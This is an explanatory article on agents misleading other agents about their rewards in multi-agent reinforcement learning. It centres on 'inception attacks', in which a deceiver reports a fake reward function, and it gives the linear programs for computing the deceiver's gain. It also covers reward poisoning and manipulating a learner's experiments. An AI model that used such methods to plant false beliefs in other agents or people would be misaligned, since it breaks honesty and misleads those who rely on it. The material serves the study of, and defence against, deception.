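# Misleading other agents about rewards in multi-agent reinforcement learning

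## What does it mean to mislead an agent about rewards?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies several agents acting in a shared environment. An agent is any program that chooses actions. After each action it receives a number, called a reward, and it tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. A lone agent's reward depends on its own actions and the environment, but when there are other agents, it also depends on their actions. An agent does better if it can predict those actions, which depend largely on what the other agents are rewarded for. Any agent may therefore benefit from misleading the others about its own rewards, much as a shopper who wants a lamp might admire a rug to hide that interest from the seller.

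The vocabulary for such situations comes from game theory. "Player", "payoff" and "strategy" in game theory mean the same as "agent", "reward" and "policy" in reinforcement learning.

### A game with one step

Suppose a shopkeeper is selling a lamp and a rug, and chooses one to discount while holding firm on the price of the other. The buyer chooses which item to try to buy. Neither sees the other's choice before choosing. In each cell of the table, the first number is the shopkeeper's payoff and the second is the buyer's.

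| | Buyer goes for the lamp | Buyer goes for the rug |
|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper firm on the rug | 0, 5 | 1, 0 |
| Shopkeeper firm on the lamp | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

The shopkeeper earns 1 if the buyer chooses the full-price item and 0 otherwise. The buyer gains only from a cheap lamp. *Inception* (McMahan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses these payoffs with abstract labels for the actions; the lamp and the rug only make them easier to remember.

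A is the table of the shopkeeper's payoffs and B is the table of the buyer's. Either player may also randomise. If x lists the probabilities of the shopkeeper's two actions and y those of the buyer's, their expected payoffs are xᵀAy and xᵀBy, the averages of the cells in each table weighted by how likely each cell is.

A *best response* is a strategy that earns the most against a given strategy of the other player. Strategy x is a best response to y if xᵀAy ≥ x′ᵀAy for every alternative x′. The shopkeeper's best response is to be firm on whichever item the buyer goes for, the lamp or the rug.

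A *dominant strategy* gives a player a higher reward than every alternative, whatever the other player does. The buyer's action j is dominant if B(i, j) > B(i, k) for every row i and every other column k. The shop has no dominant strategy, though going for the lamp comes close, since it gives a higher reward in the first row and the same reward in the second. The standard example of a dominant strategy is defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, which gives a higher reward than cooperating whether the partner cooperates or defects.

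In a *Nash equilibrium* each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, so x ∈ BR(y) and y ∈ BR(x), where BR is the set of best responses. In the shop's only equilibrium without randomising, the shopkeeper is firm on the lamp and the buyer goes for the lamp. The shopkeeper would lose by switching, and the buyer gets nothing either way.

A *security strategy*, also called maximin, is the choice with the best worst-case payoff, which is the x that maximises min_y xᵀAy. The shopkeeper's security strategy is to toss a fair coin, which earns ½ on average whatever the buyer does. Any other mix earns less than ½ against one of the buyer's two choices. Computing a security strategy requires A but not B.

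*Common knowledge of rationality* means that everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* notes how important such assumptions are for justifying the solution concepts of game theory. The shop example illustrates this on a small scale. The shopkeeper cannot predict what will happen from the buyer's payoffs alone, but can by also assuming that the buyer is rational, since a rational buyer who sees any chance of a discounted lamp should go for the lamp. To predict the shopkeeper's reply, the buyer must in turn believe that the shopkeeper reasons this way.

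### Games with many steps

Most reinforcement learning problems involve more than one choice. The usual model is the Markov game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as the "stochastic game". In the finite-horizon version that McMahan and colleagues use, play begins in a state s drawn at random from a known distribution. Both players choose actions at the same time. The state and the joint action determine each player's reward and the probabilities P of moving to each possible next state. This repeats until the game ends after H steps, where H is called the horizon.

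A policy π tells a player, for every step and every state, with what probability to take each action. The value of a pair of policies for player 1 is the total reward it can expect over the whole game:

V₁(π₁, π₂) = E[R₁(s₁, a₁) + R₁(s₂, a₂) + … + R₁(s_H, a_H)],

where s_h is the state at step h and a_h the joint action taken there. R₁ is player 1's reward function, the rule that assigns it a payoff for each state and joint action. (The rule may also change from step to step.)

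In the shop, the state might record which items are still on the shelf, and the horizon might be closing time. Each state has its own payoff table, and a choice both earns a reward now and influences which table comes next. An action that loses money now can therefore be worth taking, and so can a pretence that lowers the agent's reward at first.

The definitions above still apply with V₁(π₁, π₂) in place of xᵀAy. One can picture a Markov game as a single enormous table whose rows and columns are entire policies. Many researchers ask for a *Markov perfect equilibrium*, which is stricter than an equilibrium of that table because the policies must be best responses to each other from every state and step onward, not just from the start.

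How much the players know varies. In the textbook case, they know everything, including each other's reward functions, and can calculate their plans. In McMahan and colleagues' setting, both players know the transition probabilities, but one does not know the other's true rewards. In much of reinforcement learning, an agent does not at first know even its own reward function and sees only the payoffs its actions bring, so it has to learn. It tries actions, including some that do not look best at the moment (exploration), and keeps a running estimate of what each one earns. It may also record what the other players have done and use that to predict what they will do.

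### Why an agent needs beliefs about other agents' rewards

Let q be the probability the shopkeeper assigns to the buyer going for the lamp. Being firm on the lamp then earns q on average, and being firm on the rug earns 1 − q, so the shopkeeper should be firm on the lamp if q is above ½ and on the rug if it is below. The shopkeeper's own payoffs provide no information about q.

Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, write this dependence in general form. An agent that considers an action a simulates the other agent, obtains a predicted probability P̂(b | a) for each possible reply b, and computes

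expected reward of a = Σ_b P̂(b | a) · u(a, b),

where u(a, b) is what the agent earns if it plays a and the other plays b. The agent may know u perfectly and still choose badly, because P̂ is a guess about somebody else.

A shopkeeper could get q from what the buyer or a mutual friend says about the buyer's tastes. If they say the buyer collects rugs, the shopkeeper works out what a rational rug collector would do. The shopkeeper could also get q by counting the buyer's past choices. If the buyer went for the lamp on seven of the last ten visits, q is 0.7, and the shopkeeper doesn't need any belief about the buyer's tastes.

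The shopkeeper could instead infer what the buyer wants from what the buyer does. Game theorists call a player's private characteristics, especially its true reward function, its *type*, and Bayes' rule turns observed actions into probabilities over types. Suppose the shopkeeper thinks the buyer is equally likely to be a lamp-lover or a rug-lover, and that rug-lovers pick up the rug first 80% of the time while lamp-lovers do so 20% of the time. When the buyer picks up the rug first, the probability of a rug-lover rises to 0.8. If the same thing happens on a second visit, it rises to 16/17, or about 0.94. This inference is sound as long as buyers don't choose what to pick up based on how the shopkeeper will interpret it.

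An agent does not need such forecasts in two cases. If it has a dominant strategy, its best action is the same whatever the other player does. If it plays its security strategy, it accepts a guaranteed minimum payoff and gives up anything more that a good prediction might have gained it. Otherwise, it relies on a belief that someone else may be able to influence.

### What counts as deception

Philosophers have long argued over what deception is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, the traditional definition is that to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Two features of this definition carry over well to games. First, deception doesn't require a statement. Kant's example is a man who packs a bag as if for a journey in order to catch a thief. Second, deceiving someone, unlike lying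 to them, requires that they come to believe something false.

Intention is harder to apply to programs, because one that has learned by trial and error which signals bring reward may have no intentions. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in the survey *AI Deception*, therefore define deception by its effects. A signal is deceptive if the receiver forms a belief at odds with the sender's own, acts rationally given that belief, and thereby brings the sender an actual or potential benefit. They also distinguish deception from error. A false output that happens to help its producer once is a mistake, but it begins to look like strategy when it recurs in similar situations, becomes more likely the more it benefits its producer, and demonstrably changes what the receiver does.

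A definition close to theirs suits misleading about rewards. One agent, the deceiver, gains by giving another, the victim, a false belief that the victim acts on. A "belief" is anything the victim's program treats as true when it chooses, such as a probability, a stored estimate, or a set of policies it treats as possible. The victim often ends up worse off, but the definition doesn't require this.

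Many authors use a broader definition that counts hiding information as deception. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) takes its theory from the military strategists Bell and Whaley, who hold that one can distort perceived reality either by "showing the false" or by "hiding the true". *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an experiment with language-model agents playing the social game Among Us, likewise lists hiding information alongside falsifying a claim. Philosophers disagree about whether hiding information is deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the objection that a person who does not know the capital of Estonia is in a different state from one who wrongly thinks it is Riga.

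The narrower usage is better for games because uninformed agents and misinformed agents need different remedies. A buyer who keeps a blank face leaves the shopkeeper at q = ½, and a shopkeeper who knows it is uninformed can toss its coin. If the buyer pretends to love rugs, the shopkeeper becomes confident in a false belief and has no apparent reason to take precautions. Silence also counts as misleading when the other agent infers something false from it.

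An agent can randomise its play without misleading anyone. A player who announces a coin toss and then tosses the coin is unpredictable, but its opponent's beliefs about it are all true. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) calls play non-deceptive if it follows a fixed mixed strategy that everyone knows. It thus rejects the approach of game theorists who model deception as randomisation because they often treat bluffing in poker that way. The paper's example of deception is a pool shark who plays badly until a stranger agrees to play for money.

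Some false statements also fall outside the definition because they fool nobody. The philosopher Thomas Carson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imagines two hardened negotiators who routinely misstate their limits. Each knows that the other does this, and knows that the other expects the same in return. When one says "That is the highest I can go," the other doesn't form a false belief.

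### Four routes to a false belief

An agent can mislead another about rewards, or about the behavior they lead to, in four main ways. These differ in what the victim gets wrong and what the deceiver must control.

| Route | What the victim believes falsely | What the deceiver must control |
|---|---|---|
| Stating a fake reward function | What the deceiver wants, and so how it will play | What the victim hears or reads about the deceiver's rewards |
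| Imitating another type | What the deceiver wants, as inferred from its actions | Its own actions, for as long as the victim is drawing conclusions |
| Distorting a forecast of play | That the deceiver will go on acting as it has so far | The sequence of its own actions and the moment of the switch |
| Distorting a learner's estimate of its own rewards | What the victim's own actions earn | The victim's feedback, directly or through actions timed to its experiments |

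A fake reward function is one that the deceiver wants others to believe it has. McMahan and colleagues use the term "inception attack" for choosing a fake reward function so that the victim's response benefits the deceiver. The deceiver can spread the lie through an announcement, a third party or planted news. It gives up no reward during play by doing so, but the lie works only if the victim gives the source some credence. To choose a good lie, the deceiver also needs to know the victim's payoffs so that it can predict the victim's response.

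An agent can deceive by imitation using only its behaviour. When the buyer picks up the rug, the shopkeeper uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about what the buyer wants. But the deceiver must act against its real preferences for a time. It must also predict what the victim will conclude from each action, which depends on how many layers of "what you think I think" each side can model.

From the outside, distorting a victim's forecast looks much like misleading it about the deceiver's type, since in both cases the deceiver behaves one way and then another. But a victim that only forecasts actions need not have any view of what the deceiver wants. The opponents that Ahmadi and colleagues study, for example, respond only to how often each action has occurred. The pool shark could be doing either. A stranger who concludes "this person is a poor player" has misjudged a type, while one who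 notes nine misses in ten shots and bets on another miss has made a bad forecast. Ahmadi and colleagues distinguish their subject from earlier work on Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds after seeing it. In that work, the follower misreports its type or commits to a fake payoff table so that the leader commits to something the follower likes.

The last route is to mislead the victim about its own payoffs. The most direct method is *reward poisoning*, which means altering the rewards that a learner observes or is trained on. McMahan and colleagues point out that this may be impossible if the victim already knows its own preferences, whereas a deceiver's preferences are usually private and so easier to fake.

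A subtler way to mislead a learner leaves every payoff it observes genuine. *The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (2026) considers a learner that makes small random changes to its action, observes the resulting payoffs, and estimates from many such changes which direction is an improvement. This estimation method assumes that the other player's moves are unrelated to the changes. If the opponent finds out what the changes are, it can add a matching adjustment to its own action, and the learner will attribute the opponent's effect on the payoff to its own choices. In the shop, the owner varies the price of the lamp slightly from day to day to find out what buyers will pay. A buyer who learns of the experiment can come in only on the cheaper days. The owner then concludes from accurate sales records that the lamp is overpriced.

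## How does a false reward function change play, and what does a cautious victim do?

The most direct way to mislead another agent about one's rewards is to state a fake reward function. The effect depends on how the victim interprets the lie, which McMahan and colleagues model precisely. Their deceiver knows both players' true reward functions. The victim knows its own reward function, R₁, and has a report of the deceiver's, R₂†, which may be false.

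### From a report to a belief set

A report about the deceiver's rewards matters to the victim only as a clue to how the deceiver will play. The victim therefore converts R₂† into a *belief set*, Π_b, which contains every policy that it thinks the deceiver might use. McMahan and colleagues give three examples:

- A naive victim is sure of one particular policy, so its belief set has a single member.
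- A secure victim gives the report no weight and includes every possible policy.
- A rational victim takes the report as true and assumes that the deceiver is rational. It solves the game in which its own rewards are R₁ and the deceiver's are R₂†, and its belief set contains the deceiver's half of each solution. If "solution" means Nash equilibrium, the set holds every policy that the deceiver plays in some equilibrium of the reported game.

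A victim that suspects the report is only roughly right can also hedge by considering a range of reward functions around R₂† and including in its belief set the policies that would suit any of them. The set is then larger but still depends on the report.

A belief set is cruder than a probability distribution because it includes or excludes each policy, with no likelihoods attached to the included ones. The victim therefore cannot calculate an average payoff and needs another way to choose.

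### What each player does

McMahan and colleagues assume *worst-case rationality*, which means that each player picks the policy whose lowest payoff, over everything it considers possible, is highest. The victim's optimal policies are

Π₁* = argmax_{π₁} min_{π₂ ∈ Π_b} V₁(π₁, π₂).

The inner minimum is what a given victim policy would earn against the most damaging policy in the belief set. The outer maximum means that the victim chooses the policy with the highest such minimum. This policy is the security strategy if the belief set contains every policy, and an ordinary best response if it contains only one.

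The deceiver knows R₁ and the belief set, so it can solve the victim's problem too. It then solves its own:

V₂*(R₂†) = max_{π₂} min_{π₁ ∈ Π₁*} V₂(π₁, π₂).

The deceiver is also cautious, but only about how the victim breaks ties. It knows that the victim will play a policy in Π₁*, and if several policies tie for the victim, it assumes that the victim will pick the one that is worst for the deceiver.

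The lie benefits the deceiver because the victim guards only against policies in the belief set, while the deceiver may choose any policy, including one outside that set.

### The lie in the shop

In the previous section's shop example, the buyer got nothing from a full-price lamp. Suppose the buyer gains 1 instead. The shopkeeper is the victim, and its payoff is again listed first. The rows and columns have their usual labels, U, D, L and R (up, down, left, right).

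| | L: buyer goes for the lamp | R: buyer goes for the rug |
|---|---|---|
| U: shopkeeper firm on the rug | 0, 5 | 1, 0 |
| D: shopkeeper firm on the lamp | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Going for the lamp is now a dominant strategy for the buyer, who earns 5 rather than 0 against U and 1 rather than 0 against D. A shopkeeper who knows the buyer's payoffs predicts L and plays D, so each player gets 1.

Now suppose the buyer spreads word that it likes rugs. In the published version of their paper, McMahan and colleagues use a fake table in which R pays the deceiver slightly more than L in both rows. Here, the buyer's fake payoffs could be 5 and 5 + ε in the top row and 1 and 1 + ε in the bottom row, for any small ε > 0. R is dominant in the reported game, so a rational shopkeeper's belief set contains only R. The shopkeeper plays U and expects to earn 1. The buyer then chooses the discounted lamp, and the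 result is (0, 5).

A secure shopkeeper ignores the rumour and tosses a coin, since its own payoffs haven't changed. The buyer chooses the lamp, which gives it 5 or 1 with equal chance, because the rug gives it nothing. The expected payoffs are 0.5 for the shopkeeper and 3 for the buyer.

The buyer therefore earns 5 if the shopkeeper believes the lie, 3 if the shopkeeper believes nothing, and 1 if the shopkeeper believes the truth. In this shop, a buyer who loves the lamp has no reason to be honest, even if the shopkeeper won't believe its lies.

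In McMahan and colleagues' example, the buyer gets 0 at (D, L) instead of the 1 in this table. The true game then has infinitely many equilibria, although they state that (D, L) is the only one. Against D, the buyer gets 0 from either action, so it may mix them freely, and D remains the shopkeeper's best response as long as L has a probability of at least ½. A rational shopkeeper who knows the truth would have all of these mixtures in its belief set. Its guarantee would be ½, which it could reach by playing D with any probability from ½ to 1. The buyer would still be guaranteed only 0, so the example still illustrates the point, but they are wrong that the buyer would "always" get 0. Changing the 0 to 1 removes the ties.

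### How much doubt is enough?

The shopkeeper can also partly doubt the rumour. Let the belief set contain every strategy that plays L with a probability p between 0 and some limit q. At q = 0 the shopkeeper is certain of R, and at q = 1 it is secure.

If the shopkeeper plays U with probability x, it earns x(1 − p) + (1 − x)p. When x is above ½, the worst case in the belief set is p = q, which gives

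q + x(1 − 2q).

When x is below ½, the worst case is p = 0, which gives x. If q is less than ½, both expressions rise with x, so the shopkeeper always plays U, as it would if it had no doubt. If q is more than ½, the first expression falls as x rises, so the best choice is x = ½, the coin toss.

| Belief set | Shopkeeper's play | Shopkeeper's calculated guarantee | Shopkeeper's actual payoff | Buyer's payoff |
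|---|---|---|---|---|
| R for certain | U | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| L with probability up to 0.3 | U | 0.7 | 0 | 5 |
| L with probability up to 0.45 | U | 0.55 | 0 | 5 |
| L with probability up to 0.6 | Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Anything | Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |

Below the threshold, doubt lowers what the shopkeeper expects to earn but doesn't change what it does, so it gives no protection. Above the threshold, the shopkeeper is as safe as if it had ignored the rumour. A limit of 0.6 still excludes the buyer's actual strategy, which is to play L for certain, but this does no harm because the coin toss earns ½ against any strategy. At exactly ½, every x from ½ to 1 ties, so the deceiver can count on only 3, although it may get 5.

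The threshold depends on the victim's payoffs. The more a lie promises the victim, the more suspicious the victim must be before it changes its choice. Suppose that the shopkeeper earns a from a full-price rug and b from a full-price lamp. The threshold is then a/(a + b), the probability of L at which U and D do equally well. If a full-price rug earned 3 and a full-price lamp 1, the shopkeeper would have to allow L a probability of more than ¾ before its doubts changed its choice.

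The same reasoning works in any one-step game. The deceiver always has at least one strategy that keeps the victim from getting more than its security value, whatever the victim does. In the shop, that strategy is an even mix of L and R. If the belief set includes such a strategy, the victim cannot guarantee itself more than its security value. Otherwise, the victim calculates a higher guarantee and may take risks to get it.

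Gould and Vamvoudakis (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Honey-X Deception in Zero-Sum Games*, found a case where suspecting a lie never helps the victim. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a false payoff table misleads the victim about both players' payoffs. The deceiver chooses a row, and the victim chooses a column. Both know that the absolute changes in each column can add up to at most Δ. A trusting victim plays the security strategy of the announced table. A robust victim prepares for the worst lie within the limit, but plays the same way as the trusting victim for every Δ.

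Whatever the victim plans, the worst lie overstates by Δ every payoff in the row that the deceiver is about to play. This lowers every plan's worst case by exactly Δ, so the plan that looked best before still looks best. In the shop, by contrast, the shopkeeper worries only that the buyer may want the lamp. That possibility counts against U and in favour of D, so enough doubt changes the decision. Knowing that a report may be wrong by some amount helps the victim only if the possible errors hurt some plans more than others.

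### Computing both players' choices

The victim's problem has a minimum inside a maximum, and the deceiver's problem adds another such pair on top. McMahan and colleagues reduce the whole calculation to two linear programs. A linear program is the problem of finding the highest or lowest value of a weighted sum of variables, subject to limits on other weighted sums of those variables. Standard software solves such problems in polynomial time, so the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

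To do this they need an assumption that they call finite generation. The belief set must consist of all the mixtures of a finite list of strategies y₁, …, y_K. For a given x, the victim's payoff against a mixture is an average of its payoffs against the strategies in the list, so the lowest payoff always occurs at one of the listed strategies. The victim only has to check K cases. With A as its payoff table, it solves

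maximise z
subject to z ≤ xᵀAy_k for k = 1, …, K,
with the entries of x non-negative and adding up to 1.

The program maximizes z, a lower bound on the victim's payoff, and z* denotes the maximum. For a secure victim, the list consists of the deceiver's actions, and the program becomes the one George Dantzig gave for security strategies in 1951.

For the shopkeeper who allows L a probability of up to 0.3, the list has two entries, R for certain and L with probability 0.3. These give the constraints z ≤ x and z ≤ 0.3 + 0.4x. The solution is x = 1 with z* = 0.7, as in the table above.

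The deceiver starts from z*. The victim's optimal strategies are those that reach the floor in all K cases. Against a fixed strategy y, and with B as its own payoff table, the deceiver's worst case is therefore

minimise xᵀBy
subject to xᵀAy_k ≥ z* for k = 1, …, K,
with the entries of x non-negative and adding up to 1.

This is a linear program too, but the deceiver wants to maximise its result over y, and a maximum of minima is not a linear program. The way out is duality. Every linear program that minimises something has a partner, its dual, that maximises something else and reaches the same value. Replacing the inner minimum with its dual leaves two maximisations in a row, which merge into one:

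maximise z*(w₁ + … + w_K) − α
subject to α + (By)_i − (A′w)_i ≥ 0 for each of the victim's actions i,
with w ≥ 0 and the entries of y non-negative and adding up to 1.

A′ is the table whose columns are Ay₁, …, Ay_K. The new variables are a weight w_k for each listed strategy and a number α that can be positive or negative.

Together, w and α certify a minimum payoff for the deceiver. To see why, take any optimal strategy x for the victim, multiply the constraint for each action i by the probability x_i, and add them all up. The result is

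xᵀBy ≥ xᵀA′w − α ≥ z*(w₁ + … + w_K) − α,

where the second step holds because x reaches the floor z* in every case. The deceiver therefore earns at least the certified amount, whichever optimal strategy the victim picks. The program looks for the strategy y with the best certificate.

In the example with q = 0.3, the buyer plays L, and the certificate is w₁ = 0, w₂ = 10 and α = 2, which gives 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5. The weights also measure how much the deceiver depends on the victim's precision. If the shopkeeper is slightly careless and accepts any strategy with a guarantee of at least 0.69 instead of 0.7, it may play U with a probability as low as 0.975, and the buyer is sure of only 4.9. The deceiver's loss of 0.1 is the victim's slip of 0.01 multiplied by the total weight of 10.

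Near the threshold, the lie can fail if the shopkeeper's play is even slightly suboptimal. With q = 0.49, the shopkeeper can guarantee at most 0.51, while a coin toss guarantees 0.50. A shopkeeper who does not care about a difference of 0.01 may toss the coin, so the buyer can count on only 3 instead of 5. This matters in reinforcement learning because learned policies are seldom exactly optimal.

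The method is fast only if K is small. K may be large for a rational victim's belief set, since a game can have very many equilibria. McMahan and colleagues acknowledge that the victim's problem may be intractable for some belief sets. A deceiver can avoid this difficulty by choosing a lie that reduces the belief set to one policy, as the rug rumour does.

### Games with many steps

In a Markov game, the two programs run once for every state at every step, starting from the last step. After the last step, there is nothing left to earn, so all values are 0. Moving backwards, the deceiver builds a pair of payoff tables for each state s at step h:

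Q_{i,h}(s, a₁, a₂) = R_{i,h}(s, a₁, a₂) + Σ_{s′} P_h(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) V*_{i,h+1}(s′).

Each table entry is player i's immediate reward plus the expected worst-case value of the next state. The deceiver uses the victim's table in place of A and its own in place of B, solves both linear programs, and stores the resulting values for use one step earlier, a procedure called backward induction. With |S| states and a horizon of H, this takes 2·H·|S| linear programs.

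Suppose that the shop opens for two days, has only one lamp, and that everything is worth twice as much to both players on the second day. If the buyer goes for the lamp on the first day, both players earn nothing on the second. The shopkeeper believes that the buyer wants rugs on both days. On the second day, it therefore plays U and expects 2, while the buyer takes the lamp for 10. Adding these values to the first day's payoffs wherever the lamp remains gives the table for the first day:

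| | L: lamp | R: rug |
|---|---|---|
| U: firm on the rug | 0, 5 | 3, 10 |
| D: firm on the lamp | 1, 1 | 2, 10 |

The shopkeeper predicts R and plays U. The buyer prefers 10 to 5, so it buys a rug on the first day and waits for the lamp. The shopkeeper expected 3 in total but earns 1. In this model, the buyer is only waiting for the better price when it buys the rug, although the purchase looks like an effort to keep up the pretence. The shopkeeper would have gone on believing the rumour anyway.

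Backward induction also requires finite generation to hold separately at each stage, which means the victim must believe that the deceiver may mix the listed policies differently in every state and at every step. If the list contains "always the lamp" and "always the rug", the belief set also contains a buyer who wants the lamp on Monday and the rug on Tuesday. A shopkeeper who knows that buyers have stable tastes cannot build that knowledge into the belief set.

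The definition of the victim's behaviour also allows policies that the algorithm does not account for, because Π₁* contains every policy that maximises the victim's worst case from the start of the game. Suppose that the shop has the original payoffs on both days, restocks the lamp overnight, and records what the buyer chose. A shopkeeper certain that the buyer will choose R expects never to see a second day that follows L. Its plan for such a day does not affect the worst case it calculates, so the definition permits any plan there, including D. A lying buyer who chooses L does reach that day, and can then count on only 5 + 1 = 6, whereas the algorithm returns 5 + 5 = 10. The algorithm's answer is right if the victim stays optimal by its own false beliefs in every state, even one it had thought impossible, and the proof uses this stronger condition.

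Similar problems with uncertain rewards can be much harder to solve. *Roping in Uncertainty* (McMahan, Artiglio and Xie, 2024) studies robust Markov games, in which each player prepares for the worst game in a set of possible games and both players must best-respond to each other. It also lets the uncertainty vary separately from state to state. The paper proves that, even in a one-step zero-sum game with uncertain rewards, finding such an equilibrium is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary game, although it is tractable for some common kinds of uncertainty. The inception model is easier because the victim responds to its belief set, not to the deceiver's actual behavior. The deceiver can therefore solve the victim's problem first and then its own, without searching for a pair of policies that are best responses to each other.

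### What other theories assume the victim knows

Game theorists studied players with unknown rewards long before this model. The standard treatment is Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967), which starts from an infinite regress. Player 1's choice depends on what it thinks player 2's payoffs are, but also on what it thinks player 2 thinks player 1's payoffs are, and so on. To avoid this regress, Harsanyi imagined a lottery that assigns each player a type before the game starts. Each player learns its own type, and everyone knows the odds of the lottery. An equilibrium of this enlarged game is called a Bayes-Nash equilibrium.

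In the shop example, the lottery produces a lamp-lover with probability p and a rug-lover otherwise. Each type has a dominant strategy, so the shopkeeper expects L with probability p and plays its best response to that. It may misjudge a particular buyer, but over many buyers its average payoff is the larger of p and 1 − p, which is at least ½. This protection depends on knowing the correct odds, as Harsanyi's shopkeeper does. The victim of an inception attack lacks it because the deceiver supplies the victim's belief.

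The second part of Harsanyi's work has a section on exploiting an opponent's erroneous beliefs, and the third part discusses players whose probabilities are inconsistent with each other. McMahan and colleagues add a deceiver who chooses the false belief, and a way to compute what the deceiver gains.

Bayes-Nash equilibria can change sharply with small changes in the players' beliefs. In 1983, Bengt Holmström and Roger Myerson proposed a more robust concept, the *ex-post equilibrium*, which remains a Nash equilibrium whatever the players' types turn out to be. A player needs to know which types are possible but not how likely they are. Often no such equilibrium exists. In the shop, the only best response is D to a lamp-lover and U to a rug-lover, so no single strategy is a best response to both.

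Michele Aghassi and Dimitris Bertsimas introduced *robust games* in 2006. Players in these games also know only a set of possible payoffs, and they choose the strategy with the best worst-case payoff over that set. A shopkeeper who reasons this way and considers both types possible tosses its coin. McMahan and colleagues take worst-case rationality from this work, but they argue that neither robust games nor Bayesian games fit their problem, because both require the victim to know something definite about the deceiver's possible rewards.

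| Model | What the victim knows about the other player's rewards | What it does in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-Nash equilibrium | The possible types and their true probabilities | U if lamp-lovers are the minority, D if they are the majority |
| Ex-post equilibrium | The possible types | No strategy qualifies |
| Robust game | A set that includes the truth | Tosses a coin |
| Inception model | A report that may be false | U, unless it allows L a probability of more than ½ |

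In the first three models, the victim always considers the truth possible. The inception model drops this condition, so it is the only one of the four in which a victim can act correctly by its own standards and still earn less than its security value.

### The limits of worst-case caution

Worst-case reasoning guarantees the victim at least z* only if the deceiver's actual policy is in the belief set. In the shop example, the rumour works by keeping L out of that set, so the shopkeeper guards against policies the buyer isn't using. A larger belief set makes the guarantee more likely to hold, but it never raises z* and may lower it.

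Caution can therefore reduce the shopkeeper's income. A shopkeeper who trusts what buyers say about themselves earns 1 from every honest buyer, whether they prefer lamps or rugs, and 0 from every liar. One who ignores what they say earns ½ on average from every buyer, so caution is worthwhile on average only if more than half of the buyers lie. A secure shopkeeper considers only the worst case, not the proportion of liars. It would toss its coin even if only one buyer in a thousand lied, and would lose almost half of its income by doing so.

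*Insights on the Theory of Robust Games* (2020) treats such losses in general. It measures uncertainty on a scale from 0 (no uncertainty) to 1 (the maximum) and defines an "opportunity cost of uncertainty" in terms of extra profit. By the shopkeeper's own calculations, the corresponding cost is q until q reaches ½, and ½ from then on. These calculations assume that the belief set is correct. When the rumour is false, a shopkeeper with a limit of 0.3 thinks its doubts have cost it 0.3 but has actually lost the full 1.

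The deceiver's gains are conditional too. McMahan and colleagues assume that the belief set is common knowledge, so the deceiver knows exactly how the victim will respond. Gould and Vamvoudakis show what happens without any such knowledge. If their deceiver prepares for every possible response by the victim, lying gains it nothing, and it might as well play the equilibrium of the true game. Common knowledge is also an awkward assumption from the victim's side. The victim knows that the deceiver can predict its response, and yet it never considers that the deceiver might take advantage of this by playing something outside the belief set. (Which assumption to blame is a question for a later section.)

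Another weakness is that the victim forms its belief set once and never revises it. This makes no difference in a one-step game but matters a great deal over many steps. Suppose the shop has the original payoffs for ten days and restocks the lamp every night. On the first day the buyer goes for the lamp, which a shopkeeper certain of R had thought impossible. In the model, the shopkeeper still expects R every day after that, so it ends with 0 and the buyer ends with 50.

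A shopkeeper who stopped believing the rumour on first seeing L, and played D from then on, would end up earning 9 a day, and the buyer 14. The secure shopkeeper, tossing its coin every day, would average 5, and the buyer 30. In this shop, trusting the rumour and then checking it against the buyer's behaviour therefore earns the shopkeeper more than constant suspicion if the game lasts more than two days. It also keeps the full profit from honest buyers.

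Checking works so well here because the buyer gains nothing by waiting and going for the rug first. Its best choice is to take the lamp on the first day, which shows that the rumour was false. In the shop with one lamp and a more valuable second day, choosing the rug first is in the buyer's own interest, so the shopkeeper sees what the rumour led it to expect until it is too late to respond.

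## How can the most profitable false reward be computed?

The calculations so far took the fake reward function as given and worked out how both players respond to it. A deceiver would also like to choose the fake. McMahan and colleagues define an optimal inception attack as a fake reward function R₂† that attains

V₂* = max_{R₂†} V₂*(R₂†),

where V₂*(R₂†) is, as before, the payoff that the deceiver can count on once the victim has responded to the report.

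### Why the search is hard

Finding the most profitable false reward is a two-level optimisation problem. At the upper level, the deceiver chooses a false reward. At the lower level, the victim solves a maximisation problem that depends on that false reward, and the deceiver's payoff depends on the victim's solution. A false reward consists of one number for every step, state and joint action, so there are infinitely many candidates, and testing each one requires the full calculation from the previous section.

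Trial and error by small adjustments doesn't help much either. Suppose the buyer in the shop reports that the rug is worth ε more to it than the lamp, whatever the shopkeeper does. If ε is negative, the shopkeeper expects L and the buyer earns 1, and if ε is positive, the shopkeeper expects R and the buyer earns 5. At zero the buyer claims to be indifferent, so every mix of L and R belongs to some equilibrium of the reported game, the shopkeeper tosses its coin, and the buyer earns 3. Because the payoff is flat everywhere else, a program that nudged ε up or down and kept whatever helped would usually get the same payoff after each nudge.

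Results on related problems suggest that no fast method works in every case. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (Sugishita and Carvalho, 2025) studies a leader and a follower who each face a linear program. Each program is easy to solve alone, but the combination is NP-hard, which means that it is at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known polynomial-time method. This is true even if the leader chooses only a single number between 0 and 1. In the proof, the follower's program extracts the base-3 digits of that number, and each digit encodes the answer to one yes-or-no question, so finding the best number requires solving a logic puzzle with one unknown per digit. The problem is also NP-hard if the follower breaks ties against the leader, which is what a cautious deceiver assumes about its victim.

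*Honest signaling in zero-sum games is hard, and lying is even harder* (2015) studies a deceiver who knows which of many possible zero-sum games the players are in and sends signals about it. When payoffs are between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to find a lie whose payoff is within 1 − 2⁻ⁿ of the best lie's, where n grows with the size of the games. Any lie's payoff is within 1 of the best, so a fast method could guarantee the deceiver almost nothing.

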